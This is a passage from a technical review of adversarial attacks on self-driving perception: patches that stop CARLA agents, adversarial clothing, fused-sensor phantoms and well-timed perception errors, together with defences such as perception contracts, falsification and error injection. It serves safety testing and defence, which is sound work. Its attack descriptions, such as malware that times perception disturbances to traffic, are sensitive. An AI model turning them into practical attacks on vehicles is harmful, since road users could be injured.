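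Wang, Xie and colleagues also point out that, because the car remembers signs, a defence against a hidden sign needs to restore detection only once, for long enough that the car can store the sign. But to stop a fake sign, the defence has to work every time the car could detect it.

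## How planners and controllers cancel or amplify perception errors

A perception error that gets past the tracker does no harm until it changes the car's steering or speed. The planner may have other information that contradicts the error, such as a GPS route, and the controller may smooth out a brief change. But the planner and controller can also make a small error worse. If a parked car seems to have moved half a metre towards the lane, the software may brake hard because it predicts that the car is pulling out.

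### False turns and false stops

Some driving software checks the direction it is about to take against a planned route. Wong and colleagues tested whether such checks stop an attack. They used three agents (driving programs) that other teams had entered in a competition on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All three are largely end-to-end, but in two of them conventional code can still change the result.

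In those two agents, TCP and NEAT, the model predicts waypoints, which are points the car should pass through next. A PID controller turns the waypoints into steering and throttle commands. For steering, it starts from the gap e between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoints, and calculates

command = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

The three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the current gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. A brief false waypoint adds little to the accumulated gap, so a controller that depends mainly on that term hardly responds to it, but one that depends heavily on the rate of change may overreact.

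TCP and NEAT also have a rule to catch the model's ordinary mistakes. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, the agent ignores their direction and steers towards the target.

Wong and colleagues searched for an adversarial patch that would stop a car by pulling all the waypoints back to the car's own position, leaving a path of zero length. On a straight road, the stopping patches halted all three agents. The researchers repeated the TCP test three times with the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, nor did one made without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

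The researchers tried steering attacks only on TCP and NEAT, and these needed more and larger patches. They tried to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it miss a right-hand turn elsewhere, but every attempt failed. On the straight road, the patches made TCP's model predict a left turn, but the steering command didn't follow that prediction. Even when the researchers bypassed the model and fed in a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane.

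With the route rules switched off, the patches did make TCP leave its lane, but NEAT still took the right-hand turn. The researchers attribute this to NEAT's PID controller, which can't be the full explanation because the same controller let a constant false angle through when the rules were off. The patch had only weakened the model's predicted right turn, so the change may have been too small or too brief to prevent the turn.

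The stops got through because the route rule compares directions, and a car that stops isn't heading the wrong way. A rule that overrode unexpected stops would be dangerous, since some of those stops would be for real obstacles. Cautious planners are especially exposed to this kind of attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless-looking conditions made such planners stop and stay stopped.

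Wong and colleagues also examined the competition's routes and found that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. It is unknown how many attacks would succeed in the rest. The protection holds only if the GPS readings are genuine, as the study assumed. An attacker who could falsify them might use the rules to steer the car.

This small study covers two locations in one town and tests the stopping attack at only one of them. It shows that a route rule can cancel a large error in the model's output, but gives little idea of how often that would happen on real roads.

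### Errors that have to last

An attack meant to cause a false stop can also fail if the stop doesn't last long enough or if the agent often ignores real stop signs. For *Dynamic Deception*, the study of pedestrians with an adversarial flower on their T-shirts, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried 27 agents to find one that stops at stop signs and drives on when there are none. Only SimLingo did both. The researchers suggest that the competition's mild penalty for running a stop sign may have taught the other agents to give signs a low priority.

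SimLingo uses a language model to interpret the camera image, so the researchers could count how often it reported a stop sign. They removed the real sign from an intersection and put pedestrians there instead. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, but putting the adversarial flower on a standing pedestrian still raised the average number of stop-sign reports from 10.1 to 18.2 per run. When two pedestrians each carried half of the picture, the results depended on whether they moved.

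| Clothing of the two pedestrians | Full stops, standing | Full stops, walking | Stop-sign reports per run, standing | Stop-sign reports per run, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial flower | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
| Plain flower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26.3 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary clothes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 21.8 | 13.0 |

The standing pair produced more false reports than the walking pair but never stopped the car. According to the researchers, the walking pair kept pace with the car and stayed in view, so the car slowed down well before the intersection and further reports could then stop it. *AD²* states more generally that errors can cascade in a closed loop because each output affects later inputs.

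The evidence that walking matters is fairly convincing. If it made no difference, a split as uneven as five stops to none would occur only about 3% of the time. The evidence for the adversarial pattern is much weaker, since the difference between its five stops and the plain flower's three could easily be chance. On YOLOv5, the detector used to make the pattern, the adversarial flower succeeded in 32.6% of images and the plain one in 0.7%. Almost none of that advantage carried over to SimLingo, so most of the attack's effect may come from having a large red flower move with the car.

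### When sensors disagree

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor, can also cancel an error. For example, a lidar may detect a car that the camera has missed. The effect depends on how the system handles disagreements between sensors. If it reports an object only when both sensors detect it, an attacker must fool both to fake an object but only one to hide an object. If it reports anything that either sensor detects, the attacker must fool both to hide an object but only one to fake an object. In a trained fusion model, nobody sets this rule explicitly, so a tester has to find out by experiment how the model behaves.

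Sensor fusion gives little protection when the false evidence agrees across sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The fused perception model detected the false object in 85.5% of attacks across 400 recorded scenes. They edited the data directly, whereas a real attacker would need two synchronized physical devices.

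*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, one sensor at a time. The scores cover only object detection and depth estimates, so, like the 85.5% figure, they do not show whether a car would have braked or swerved.

There is evidence that attacks on fused systems can affect the vehicle's behavior. In their taxonomy of system-level attacks, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found the attacks spread fairly evenly between fused and single-sensor systems. Nearly all the attacks on fused systems required full knowledge of the model. This requirement is not specific to fusion, since only four of the 21 papers in the taxonomy describe attacks without such knowledge, so it doesn't show that fusion makes an attacker's job harder.

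### Small errors at the wrong moment

In the cases so far, large perception errors had little effect. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked instead for perception outputs that score very well but still cause a crash. They changed the list of vehicles that reached the tracker and planner rather than attacking a camera or detector. They deleted a vehicle from some frames or shifted its position and orientation.

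Let m be the perception score for a whole run, where 1 is perfect, and let r be negative if the car breaks a driving rule, for example by colliding. The task is to

maximise m subject to r < 0.

An exact solution would require checking every possible sequence of errors, so the researchers searched in two phases. They first hid one vehicle at a time for the entire run and noted which omissions caused a collision. For each of those vehicles, they then repeatedly halved the range of possible start and end times to find the shortest detection gap that still caused a collision. Runs with these gaps are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

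In the second phase, they made small random changes that restored some of the missing detections, usually with slight errors in position or angle. They kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed. Starting this phase from perfect perception would not have worked, because the system tolerates most small errors and the search would have had no crash to improve on.

They tested two planners in five scenarios. One calculates a path by optimisation, and the other follows a lane and keeps its distance with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. Before the search, they had tuned the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collision in any scenario. The search still found collisions in all five.

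| Planner and manoeuvre | Detections missed | Average position error | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping, following a car | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Lane-keeping, following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Optimising, overtaking | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Optimising, right turn | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Optimising, left turn | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

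The score here is the nuScenes detection score, a widely used measure that combines missed and false detections with errors in the boxes. Most of the failures scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded driving. In the left turn, the car crashed after one missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres. That average doesn't show when the errors occurred. An error of 2.3 metres in ten detections and none in the rest would give the same average, and the search concentrated the errors at moments when the car was close to another vehicle.

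The failures are isolated. When the researchers added small random changes to the errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared while the perception score stayed high. A roadside attacker would therefore need a pattern that produced almost exactly the right sequence of errors, and the researchers did not try to make one. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, although the researchers saw little difference when they compared this setup with a full closed-loop simulation.

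Isolated pockets of failure can still matter in ordinary driving, because a statistical model of the detector's errors rated each failure as fairly likely and there may be a great many such pockets. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate their total probability, so nobody can show that it is low enough. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a similar search using a learned model of detector errors and also reports collisions from errors no larger than the real detector's. These errors mainly affected speed, for example by causing sudden acceleration in stationary traffic.

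Some harmful sequences are much less delicate. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a paint pattern for a vehicle that shifts its detected position a little more in each frame as the viewing angle changes. The shift averaged 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames. A tracker registers this as sideways motion, and a prediction module projects the motion forward. The predicted paths with and without the pattern differed by about three metres on average. The planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one combination of tracker, predictor and planner, and in 62.2% with another.

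A larger shift did not always cause more braking. When Ju and colleagues removed the part of the optimisation that rewarded even growth from frame to frame, the final shift was 0.51 metres, and the two systems braked hard in 26.7% and 41.7% of cases. When they instead removed the part that made the pattern less sensitive to small changes in the vehicle's position and angle, the shift was only 0.43 metres, but the systems braked hard in 46.7% and 48.3% of cases. Steadier growth doesn't explain the difference, because in both versions the shift grew from frame to frame in only a little over half of the cases.

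These percentages need careful interpretation because the researchers rendered the pattern onto recorded video and counted any deceleration of at least 3 m/s² as hard braking, which is gentler than the 3.4 m/s² that the stop-sign researchers treated as safe. A version that moved the vehicle by 12 centimetres led to hard braking in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases, so the planners may sometimes brake this much with almost no cause. The pattern also barely worked on detectors other than the one used to make it.

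### Precision and safety under the same attack

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) found mismatches in both directions. They attacked two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which locate objects in three dimensions using a pair of cameras. One attack made tiny changes to every pixel, which requires access to the camera images inside the car. The other pasted a small patch into the scene.

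For each of 600 recorded scenes, the researchers gave the detector's output to a planner, which looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead. A scene counted as safe if the planner found a path and the path hit nothing. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. The results below are for easily visible objects and a car that stays in its lane.

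| Detector and attack | Average precision | Planner found a path | Planned paths with a collision | Safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, all pixels changed (one step) | 22.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch anywhere | 53.2% | 81.2% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the car's direction | 47.8% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |

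Changing every pixel cut DSGN's precision by more than two-thirds but had no visible effect on safety. The patches reduced Stereo R-CNN's precision far less, yet in the worst case barely more than half of the scenes remained safe.

The location of the false objects explains this. Changes to all the pixels produced many false objects, but almost all were beside the road, outside the car's planned path. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the complex texture of roadsides makes false objects easier to create there. When they replaced the roadside in test images with road texture, the false objects disappeared. A patch produces only a few false objects, but they can block the lane. When a patch was on a side of the image that the car wasn't heading toward, however, Stereo R-CNN's safe rate was 90.1%, about the same as without an attack.

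A scene counts as "safe" here only if the planner finds a path, and scenes in which it found none account for nearly all of the drop from 95.3% to 54.7%. A real car in that position would probably stop, which can be dangerous in traffic but is a different harm from driving into something.

The researchers call precision and safety "decoupled", but some of their own results don't support so strong a claim. With Stereo R-CNN, the most intense pixel changes raised the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 3.3% to 11.3% when the car was moving to the right-hand lane. The study also planned a path only once per scene and did not close the loop, so a false object that a tracker would have discarded could still block the path.

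### Targeted and untargeted failure chains

The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues divides the chains that lead from a model error to a vehicle failure into targeted and untargeted. In a targeted chain, the attacker chooses a model error because it leads to a particular failure. In one of the papers, for example, researchers painted three white dots on the road, which the car detected as a lane marking and followed into the opposite lane. In an untargeted chain, the attacker causes any error that is easy to cause and waits to see what the vehicle does.

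A targeted chain is more effective but requires more knowledge of the vehicle. Almost all the attackers in the taxonomy knew only the vehicle's inputs and outputs, which leaves them with the untargeted chain, and that may have no effect.

The usual failure depends on the kind of model error, and so do the parts that can interrupt the chain.

| Model error | Usual failure of the vehicle | What can interrupt the chain |
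|---|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | Leaves its lane or the road | A route rule or the controller |
| Missed object | Hits the object or speeds up | The tracker's memory or another sensor |
| False object | Brakes or stops without reason | The tracker's acceptance rule or another sensor |
| Wrong sign or traffic-light colour | Ignores the signal | A map, for signs |

Several papers in the taxonomy report successful steering attacks, which seems to contradict the failures that Wong and colleagues observed. Software differences probably explain this. Wong and colleagues note that earlier steering attacks in CARLA used a model built for an older version of the simulator, while newer agents add controllers and route rules.

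Some machines, such as drones that follow people, can't have a route rule because they take their route from what their cameras detect and have no separate route to compare with a false one. One paper in the taxonomy describes a drone that was supposed to follow a person and instead followed a patch carried by another drone.

The taxonomy excludes papers that reported no vehicle failure, so it can't show how often errors are harmless. It also reports finding little research on why some model errors never affect the vehicle.

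### Which scores mislead, and in which direction

Average precision overstates the danger when an attack scatters errors over places where the car won't go, and understates it when a few errors land in the car's path. Counts of false detections and changes in a predicted steering angle tend to overstate the danger, because a false detection may be too brief to stop the car and a route rule may override the predicted angle. The nuScenes score can badly understate the danger of a few well-timed errors. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score for lane detection, shows the same problem there, with an unsafe case that has precision of about 100% and a safe case that has low scores.

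Yet the standard scores work well for ordinary errors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that common detection scores correlate strongly with how well a simulated car drives, and that the nuScenes score correlates most strongly. This is compatible with the crashes that Sadeghi and colleagues found. Ordinary errors are spread over many objects and moments, so a detector that makes more errors will usually make more dangerous ones. An attacker can choose errors that break this correlation, so a good score on ordinary data offers little protection.

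The correlation also comes from tests with a single planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same perception output can score differently when a different planner reacts to it. A manufacturer that changes its planner may therefore need to reassess perception errors it had judged harmless.

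## What the planner needs from perception, and how to test it

The effect of a perception error depends on the planner, so a tester has to find out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. If engineers can state the vehicle's tolerance as a limit, they can use that limit as the pass mark for the component-level test, instead of one taken from a benchmark.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite earlier work that found no clear link between safety requirements for a whole vehicle and performance guarantees for its perception. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes one way to supply the link, a function that scores how much a given error in a given state endangers the vehicle. Developers can use the scores when training the model and deciding which data to collect. The scores rank errors but do not define the point at which errors become unsafe, which is the purpose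 of a perception contract.

### Perception contracts

Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as its speed and the distance to the car ahead. Perception estimates part of that state, and e is the error in its estimate. A perception contract assigns to each state x a set E(x) of permitted errors. The definition by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, has two conditions, which in terms of errors are:

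1. **Conformance.** In every state x that the system can reach, and in all the light and weather that the contract covers, the actual error e lies in E(x).
2. **Correctness.** If every error lies in E(x), the planner, the controller and the physics of the vehicle keep the system in a safe state.

If both conditions hold, the closed loop is safe, because every sequence of errors that occurs is permitted and no permitted sequence leads to an unsafe state. The tester can start with a crude overestimate of the reachable states. This avoids the apparent circularity of having to know which states the system can reach before showing that it can't reach unsafe ones.

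Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The perception team guarantees that its part meets the contract, and the control team assumes this when proving correctness. Each team can then replace its own part without redoing the other's work, provided the new part still meets the contract.

The contract can be derived from the perception module or from the safety requirement. Li, Yang and colleagues build theirs from measurements of the actual module. They contrast this with calculating the weakest assumption about perception that would satisfy the safety requirement, without examining the module. The second method gives developers a target, but their existing module may fall far short of it.

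### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at constant speed v. The planner brakes with deceleration a as soon as the reported distance falls to b. The contract requires that perception overestimate the distance by at most ε and that each report reach the planner at most τ seconds after the moment it describes. That delay includes processing time and any run of missed frames.

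In the worst case, the true distance is b − ε when the report reads b, and the car travels another vτ before the planner receives it. The car then needs v²/(2a) to stop, so it stops in time if

ε + vτ ≤ b − v²/(2a).

The right-hand side is the spare distance, and the two kinds of error together must fit within it. The table uses b = 25 metres and a = 6 m/s².

| Speed | Braking distance | Spare distance | Overestimate allowed with 0.3 s delay | Overestimate allowed with 0.5 s delay |
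|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 14.6 m | 11.2 m | 9.0 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 10.0 m | 6.0 m | 3.3 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 4.6 m | none | none |

At 30 mph, a delay of 0.3 seconds (six frames at 20 frames per second) uses up 4 of the 10 spare metres. At 35 mph, the same delay uses up more than the spare distance, so the car would hit the vehicle even with perfect distance estimates. If the planner started braking at 35 metres instead of 25, the car could again tolerate an overestimate of almost 10 metres, and the same perception module would pass without any improvement.

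E(x) depends on the state because most errors on the approach don't matter. If perception reports a vehicle at 120 metres when it is 100 metres away, the error has no effect, because the planner wouldn't brake at either distance. The contract also depends on the safety requirement. Here the contract allows any underestimate, because underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early. If the requirement also ruled out needless braking, the contract would need a second bound, on underestimates.

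With a contract like this, a tester can interpret component-level results that are hard to judge on their own. For example, random noise shifted OpenPilot's close-range estimates by an average of 0.3 metres, well within the limit at 30 mph, while the strongest attack shifted them by 34 metres, far outside it.

### Measuring conformance

Nobody can derive the errors of a neural network from first principles, so Li, Yang and colleagues learned their contracts from data. In one of their two cases, a simulated aircraft lands using a camera. They ran the actual perception code on about 40,000 simulated views in different light, fitted its typical estimate for each state, and drew a margin around that estimate wide enough to contain a chosen share of the results. If a share p̂ of n random samples falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

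p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the correction is less than one percentage point.

The researchers' algorithm then checked whether the aircraft would stay within its safety limits for every permitted error. When it could not show this, it split up the starting positions, discarded the lighting conditions with the largest errors and learned a tighter contract. After 12 rounds it found a set of conditions in which the calculated flight paths were safe. The discarded conditions included a band of sun angles at which glare hid the runway markings. The aircraft stayed within the safety limits in all 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions and broke them in eight of ten under the discarded ones.

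The safety proof requires the contract to contain all of perception's estimates. The final contract contained 92.4% of them, and the proof does not cover what happens when an estimate falls outside. The 30 good landings are reassuring, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. In the other case, a drone flying through a series of gates, perception was so erratic that the researchers settled for a contract containing 72.4% of the estimates.

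They could have raised these figures by widening the contract, but a wider contract permits errors that the controller may not handle. It also permits sequences that no real detector would produce, such as a distance estimate that jumps from one limit to the other in every frame, and the proof has to cover those. A contract can therefore be too strict and reject a system that is safe in practice.

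Testers can't check every possible image, and Li, Yang and colleagues describe their perception software as well beyond the reach of neural network verification tools. Testers therefore have to sample, and the formula above holds only for views drawn in the same way as the samples. The researchers list changed operating conditions as a limitation. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for the views on which the model fails.

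### Using a contract while driving

A moving car has no access to its true state, so it cannot look up E(x). It can instead compute, from a report, the set of true states that might have produced that report. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a set for a quadcopter's camera system. A controller that used the set landed the quadcopter safely on a pad, while one without it failed.

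*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that follow another vehicle and keep to their lane. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. The researchers tested 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, every combination was safe. With a real object detector and lane detector, 45 were unsafe, all in the five kinds of bad weather, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of only 2.8%.

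The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to broken conformance, meaning that the true state had fallen outside the calculated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the correction failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios that needed it. A conformance rate, like a per-frame success rate, does not show when the errors happen.

The published results also suggest that the controller contributed to the failures. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering controller, three with another and none with the third. Some controllers may work better than others when perception violates the contract.

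### Compositional falsification

A tester can look for a case in which a system fails instead of trying to prove that it is safe. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes how to do this without searching every image the camera might record. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. The method searches the physical system and the perception model separately and uses the result of the first search to narrow the second.

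Their main example is an emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance when the car is within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect whether a vehicle is ahead.

In the first step, the researchers replaced the classifier with one that is always right and simulated the car over the whole range of starting speeds and distances. Some combinations still ended in a collision. The researchers set those cases aside because better perception could not prevent the crash.

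In **step 2**, they repeated the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong. The combinations that were safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2 form what they call the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer may decide the outcome.

**Step 3 was to search the real model in that region.** The researchers varied the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness, and sampled points spread evenly over these three dimensions. AlexNet, one of the classifiers they tested, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included few such pictures.

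In step 4, the method checks the candidates in the full system by putting the missed vehicles back into the complete simulation. If a candidate causes no violation, the method updates the region and searches again.

The table shows six candidates that all looked dangerous after step 3. The last column is in effect the smallest gap between the two vehicles, and it is negative if the car drove through the obstacle.

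| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

Half of the candidates were harmless, and neither speed nor distance alone separates them from the rest, so step 4 was necessary. For two of the collisions, the researchers moved the other vehicle sideways to a position where the classifier should recognise it. Neither collision occurred after this change, which is good evidence that the misclassification caused the original collisions.

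A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated mistake on a vehicle less than 5 metres away. A component-level test would count this as a serious failure, but the mistake had no effect because the system doesn't use the camera at that distance.

In another example, a simulated car had to brake for a cow on the road. Its classifier was 95% accurate on ordinary validation images, but most of the misclassified images the researchers tried led to a collision.

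The region of uncertainty generalizes the system-critical range for stop signs by considering speed and distance together. A security tester could keep steps 1 and 2 and then search for adversarial patterns in step 3. Dreossi and colleagues did not search for such patterns.

Even then, the method can find failures but cannot show that there are none. Step 2 also treats constant error as the worst case, but tracker hijacking works because the error stops after a few frames. "Always wrong" is easy to define for a yes-or-no classifier but harder for a detector, which can be wrong in many ways.

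### Error injection

A tester can also leave out the perception model and feed chosen errors straight to the tracker or planner, as Wang and colleagues did by deleting stop-sign detections. The tester can also add false objects, move real ones or deliver everything late. This lets testers study an error before anyone knows which attack or fault might produce it.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a general framework for such tests. They call any false perception a "hallucination", including a missed object. In their simulation, an automated car has to cross a one-way street through a line of five vehicles with the right of way. It predicts the gaps between them and adjusts its speed to reach one. The car's perception consists of the simulator's true positions plus some ordinary sensor error, and the framework adds one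 of six larger errors.

The researchers analysed 8,695 runs without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from a baseline of about 0.01.

| Injected error | What the planner receives | Odds of collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Every vehicle in a sector of 40° to 60° is missing | 4.92 times |
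| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | There is a vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Latency | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

These averages combine very different effects. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no measurable effect. Hiding or faking the first vehicle in the line raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third cut them by about three-quarters. The ranking of errors therefore applies to this intersection and this simple controller, as the researchers caution.

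The design also mixes runs with and without errors, so the odds in the table probably understate the danger of an error that is actually present. For errors meant to last a whole run, the software decided at the start whether to inject one, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs contained an error.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. It averaged 8.62 metres without injection and 1.73 metres less in the lasting-error group. But 82% of the runs in that group had no injected error, so those should have averaged 8.62 metres too. Even if the car had hit something in all the others, the group's average would have dropped by only 1.57 metres. Something besides the injected errors probably differed between the two groups. The collision results look sounder, because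 the odds were close to the baseline at probabilities of 1% and 5% and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

### Missing and false measurements in a drone team

Robotics researchers have used the same idea on real robots. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, argue that attacks on a detector, however they work, affect the rest of the robot in a few ways. The robot loses a position measurement if the detector mislabels an object, and receives a false one if the detector puts the object's bounding box in the wrong place. Attacks can also slow the detector down.

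They flew two small quadrotors that kept a fixed spacing by watching a ground robot, and disturbed the perception of one of them. A Kalman filter combined the camera's position measurements with velocity data. When a measurement was missing, the filter skipped the position correction and relied on its prediction, so its estimate became less certain. For some of the 16 experiments, the table shows the filter's own measure of uncertainty, summed over 1,000 steps.

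| Disturbance | Spacing error | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 80% of measurements missing, shorter gaps | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 80% missing, longer gaps | 0.12 m | 586 |
| 95% missing, shorter gaps | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| 95% missing, longer gaps | 0.32 m | 3,613 |
| Ten false boxes, shifted by up to 45% | 0.25 m | 46 |

At the same miss rate, longer gaps raised the uncertainty more, which fits the earlier evidence that consecutive misses do the most damage. The drones performed well until nearly all the measurements were missing. At a 95% miss rate, the spacing error was smaller for longer gaps, but with only one flight per setting, this may well be chance.

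The last row is more worrying because false boxes made the spacing error four times as large as in the undisturbed flight but hardly changed the filter's uncertainty. A robot that slows down when its filter becomes uncertain would therefore slow down when measurements are missing but continue at full speed when they are false. This is a problem for designs in which perception passes its uncertainty to the controller, as Matni and colleagues propose, unless that uncertainty also reflects deliberate deception.

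Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani created all these disturbances by hand. Their results apply to any attack with the same effects but don't show that a printed pattern could produce those effects.

### Random errors and chosen moments

Nascimento and colleagues drew their errors at random, and Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani did the same for the missing measurements. Random draws are a reasonable model of faults, but an attacker can pick the moment. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two approaches on driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no safety hazard. The systems recalculated their state many times a second, so a brief fault rarely lasted long enough to reach the brakes or steering. Most traffic situations also left room for a mistake.

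The researchers then used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults, at which moments, would turn a positive safety margin negative. They defined this margin as the free distance around the car minus the distance it needs to stop. In one example, another car cut in at motorway speed and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2, and a false throttle command at that instant caused a crash. The method selected 561 of 98,400 possible faults in under four hours, and 460 of them proved hazardous in simulation.

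The comparison exaggerates the advantage of searching. If at least 460 of the 98,400 faults were hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the same list should have included about 23 of them. The random tests found none, so they must have used mostly milder faults, such as single-bit errors in a processor. Timing still clearly matters, because the 460 hazardous faults belonged to just 68 of 7,200 scenes, and over 99% of random tests would go to the other scenes.

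*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this. Malware inside the car monitors the traffic and, at the most opportune moment, disturbs perception so briefly that the change looks like sensor noise. The well-timed errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found show that a small disturbance may be enough to cause a crash. An attacker who uses a printed pattern can't time it to the traffic, but can put it where the margin is usually small.

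Perception contracts address half of this problem. Their correctness condition covers every sequence of errors within the permitted set E(x), so an attacker gains nothing by timing those errors well. To succeed, the attacker has to push an error outside E(x), and sampled conformance rates do not measure how hard that is. Li, Yang et al. and Miao et al. varied light and weather but did not try adversarial patterns.

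A component-level test could fill that gap if it searched for the change that pushes the error furthest beyond its bound, instead of the one that fools the detector in the most frames. In the braking example, at 30 mph with a 0.3-second delay, the car must start to brake by the time the vehicle ahead is about 19 metres away. An attack would succeed only if it made that vehicle seem more than 6 metres too far away at that distance. An attack that caused larger errors only at 60 metres would fail the test, however many frames it affected.

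### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, both call for this kind of reasoning. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both standards highlight the connection between model errors and failures of the whole system. They also emphasise that developers need to understand which subsets of the possible inputs are relevant to safety and how particular types of error contribute to a failure.

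A manufacturer could use several of these methods to answer those points. The region of uncertainty is a safety-related subset of the inputs, error injection shows which types of error lead to a collision, and a perception contract states the connection as a testable condition. None of these methods gives the probability of a dangerous error. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite Burton's argument that a safety case for machine learning needs such probabilities as well as an account of how a model's weaknesses cause system failures, and that no single form of evidence is enough. Driving data cannot supply these probabilities for attacks, so the safety case has to rest on how hard it is to push perception beyond what the planner can tolerate.

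## How staged projects extend the test to the full system

Component-level test results help the people who test the full system only if somebody plans the handover. In a staged project, the team decides at the start which tests will follow the isolated one, what result each must produce before the next begins, and which data to pass on. Engineers call the required result a gate.

Projects divide this work differently. For an attack on a car's camera perception, a workable sequence has four stages.

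| Stage | Question | Real | Simulated or missing | Gate | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded data | Does the attack change the detector's output where it matters? | Detector, camera, printed sign | Tracker, planner, controller, any response by the car | More misses than with a clean sign, within the system-critical range | Error rates by distance and light, length of each run of misses |
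| 2. Closed-loop simulation | Do those errors make the car break a rule? | Driving software | Car, road, weather, usually the camera images | More violations than with a clean sign | The most dangerous conditions, a predicted violation rate |
| 3. Small-scale hardware | Does the failure survive real sensors, computers and delays? | Camera, computer, motors, printed sign | Full-size weight, speed and brakes | The violation recurs, or the team can explain why not | Measured delays and lost frames |
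| 4. Real vehicle | Does the finished car fail as predicted? | The whole car | Ordinary traffic | The measured rate agrees with the prediction | A repair and the tests that check it |

Stage 2 adds driving to the test but usually replaces stage 1's real images with rendered ones, so realism doesn't increase steadily from one stage to the next. A team therefore has to compare its simulator's images with real ones before it trusts a result from stage 2.

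### Stage 1: recorded data

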